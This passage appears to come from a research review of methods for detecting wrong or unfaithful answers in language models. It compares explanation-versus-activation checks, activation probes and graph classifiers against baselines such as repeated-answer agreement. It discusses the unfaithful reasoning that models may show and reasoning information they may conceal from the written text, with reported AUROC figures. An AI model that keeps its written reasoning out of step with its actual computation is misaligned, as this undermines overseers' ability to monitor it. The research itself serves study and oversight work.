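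Much of this difference could come from disagreement between the two models, because the words support or oppose the linear classifier's label rather than DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose a review praises the acting but calls the plot dull, and the linear classifier labels it "positive". "Dull" is then an opposing word, but if DeepSeek-R1 labels the review "negative", its explanation will naturally mention it. A program could detect this disagreement by comparing the two labels, without reading the explanation. Consistent with this interpretation, removing the opposing words from news articles raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when Patil removed random words.

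Patil reports average differences but not how well the word counts rank individual answers. The study also has no baseline that uses token probabilities or repeated answers. The most useful control would be the disagreement between the two labels.

### Comparing an explanation with the activations

Bhan and colleagues tested a true mismatch check on questions that take two steps, such as "What country does the director of *Persona* come from?" The model has to connect the film to Ingmar Bergman, and Bergman to Sweden. After the model answered, they asked it for a simple explanation. Another language model then picked out from the explanation the person or thing that linked the two steps.

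The researchers then checked whether the link named in the explanation also appeared in the activations the model produced while reading the question. They inserted those activations into a new prompt that asked the model what they represented, and counted the explanation as faithful if the resulting description contained the link. For example, the explanation "Bergman directed it" passes if the description contains "Bergman", whether or not the final answer is right.

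They sampled 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers from each model and sorted them by whether the answer, the explanation and the activations were right. These are the shares for Gemma-2-27B:

| Link named in the explanation | Link found in the activations | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same link | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Correct | Not the same link | 15.3% | 12.5% |
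| Wrong | The same wrong link | 6.4% | 17.1% |
| Wrong | Only the correct link | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Wrong | Neither link | 12.8% | 22.8% |

The explanation matches the activations in the first and third rows. A check that flagged all the other cases would flag 31% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, giving a failure AUROC of 0.54. For the other three models, the AUROC would be 0.45, 0.53 and 0.59.

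The check does so poorly because it misses the largest group of errors. In 43.1% of the wrong answers, the model had the correct link in its activations and named it in the explanation, but then got the second step wrong. For example, it might connect *Persona* to Bergman and still answer "Norway". The check doesn't flag these errors because the explanation matches the activations. The case that sounds most suspicious, where the activations contain the correct link but the explanation names a wrong one, was rare and almost equally common among right and wrong answers.

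Some mismatches probably come from errors in reading the activations. Even when the models answered correctly, the method found the correct link in only 48% to 65% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may sometimes skip the link and go straight from the film to the country, but the method could also have missed a link that was there.

Checking whether the explanation is true works somewhat better than checking whether it is faithful. Gemma-2-27B named the correct link for 77.8% of right answers and 55.6% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.61 for detecting wrong answers. Checking for truth requires a source for who directed *Persona*, but not access to the model's activations.

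Bhan and colleagues also tested explanations of how models classified news articles and legal clauses. They removed each concept mentioned in an explanation from the model's activations and measured how much the label's probability changed. Explanations were more faithful for correct labels than for wrong ones in six of eight comparisons, but the gap was often small. On news articles, Gemma-2-27B's average faithfulness was 74.0% for correct labels and 72.4% for wrong ones. Neither experiment compared the check with token probabilities or repeated answers, because both were designed to measure faithfulness.

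Activations can also help identify unfaithful reasoning without comparing it with specific ideas. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.67, and combining it with the GPT-4o-mini judge worked slightly better than using the judge alone. The probe could help someone study why a model fails, but it doesn't find the errors, because it sorts answers already known to be wrong.

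### Error detectors that ignore the explanation

A probe can also predict directly whether an answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained one on the activations at the end of a model's reasoning, using 100 problems from MATH. The probe doesn't compare the activations with the written reasoning, so it detects errors but not mismatches between the two. The table shows failure AUROCs for the model Qwen2.5-3B on 200 other problems.

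| Signal | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.823 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.721 |
| Probability of the text | 0.676 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.674 |

This is one of the few comparisons to include both token probabilities and repeated answers, and the probe clearly beat both. But the result comes from the most favourable of the five models tested on separate problems. The failure AUROCs for the other four ranged from 0.724 to 0.852, and Yuan and colleagues report the agreement baseline only for Qwen2.5-3B.

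Some of the other high scores are hard to interpret. In cross-validation on the training problems, the probe scored highest on Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.977. That model solved only 33% of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 62%. Perhaps many of the larger model's answers were cut short or marked wrong because of their format, and a probe could easily learn to recognise such answers.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the written text contained the same warning. For the first reasoning step alone, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.787, and a classifier using the step's words had 0.590. They interpret the 0.20 gap as information that the model conceals. But the text classifier used only word frequencies, so it could not follow an argument or check a sum, and a stronger classifier might have found more. The activations also reflect the question, so the probe could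 learn which problems are hard even if the first step was sound.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem tests whether the probe detects more than the problem's difficulty. Qwen2.5-3B made both right and wrong attempts at 18 problems. The probe's average error score was 0.278 for the right attempts and 0.481 for the wrong ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the published effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The probe still detected something about the attempt itself, but much of its success across problems may come from recognising difficult ones.

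Yuan and colleagues came closest to a mismatch check when they counted the wrong answers for which the model stated high confidence but the probe predicted an error. These made up 65% of the wrong answers. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones, so almost any answer would count as confident, and the rule depends almost entirely on the probe.

The probe was much less useful for improving answers. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B solve each problem 12 times and chose the attempt with the lowest error score. That attempt was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random attempt and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, using the probe to choose was slightly worse than choosing at random.

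Changing the activations didn't help much either. Shifting them away from the direction the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Replacing activations from a wrong attempt with those from a right one cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the two cut it to zero. Asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. It can still be useful as a warning, since a person can review the answer.

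Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier also detects errors, using the influence between a model's internal features to identify wrong steps. They compared it with several scores based on token probabilities, but not with agreement between repeated answers. When errors are rare, its warnings are less useful than one would expect from its AUROCs. On the logic task, only 0.2% of steps were wrong. The average precision, which summarises the share of flagged steps that are wrong across all thresholds, was just under 1%, compared with 29% on arithmetic.

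Checking for a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its activations would have missed the error in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic example, where the model multiplied too early. The multiplication feature was active and the model wrote down a multiplication, so the text and the activations agreed even though the step was wrong.
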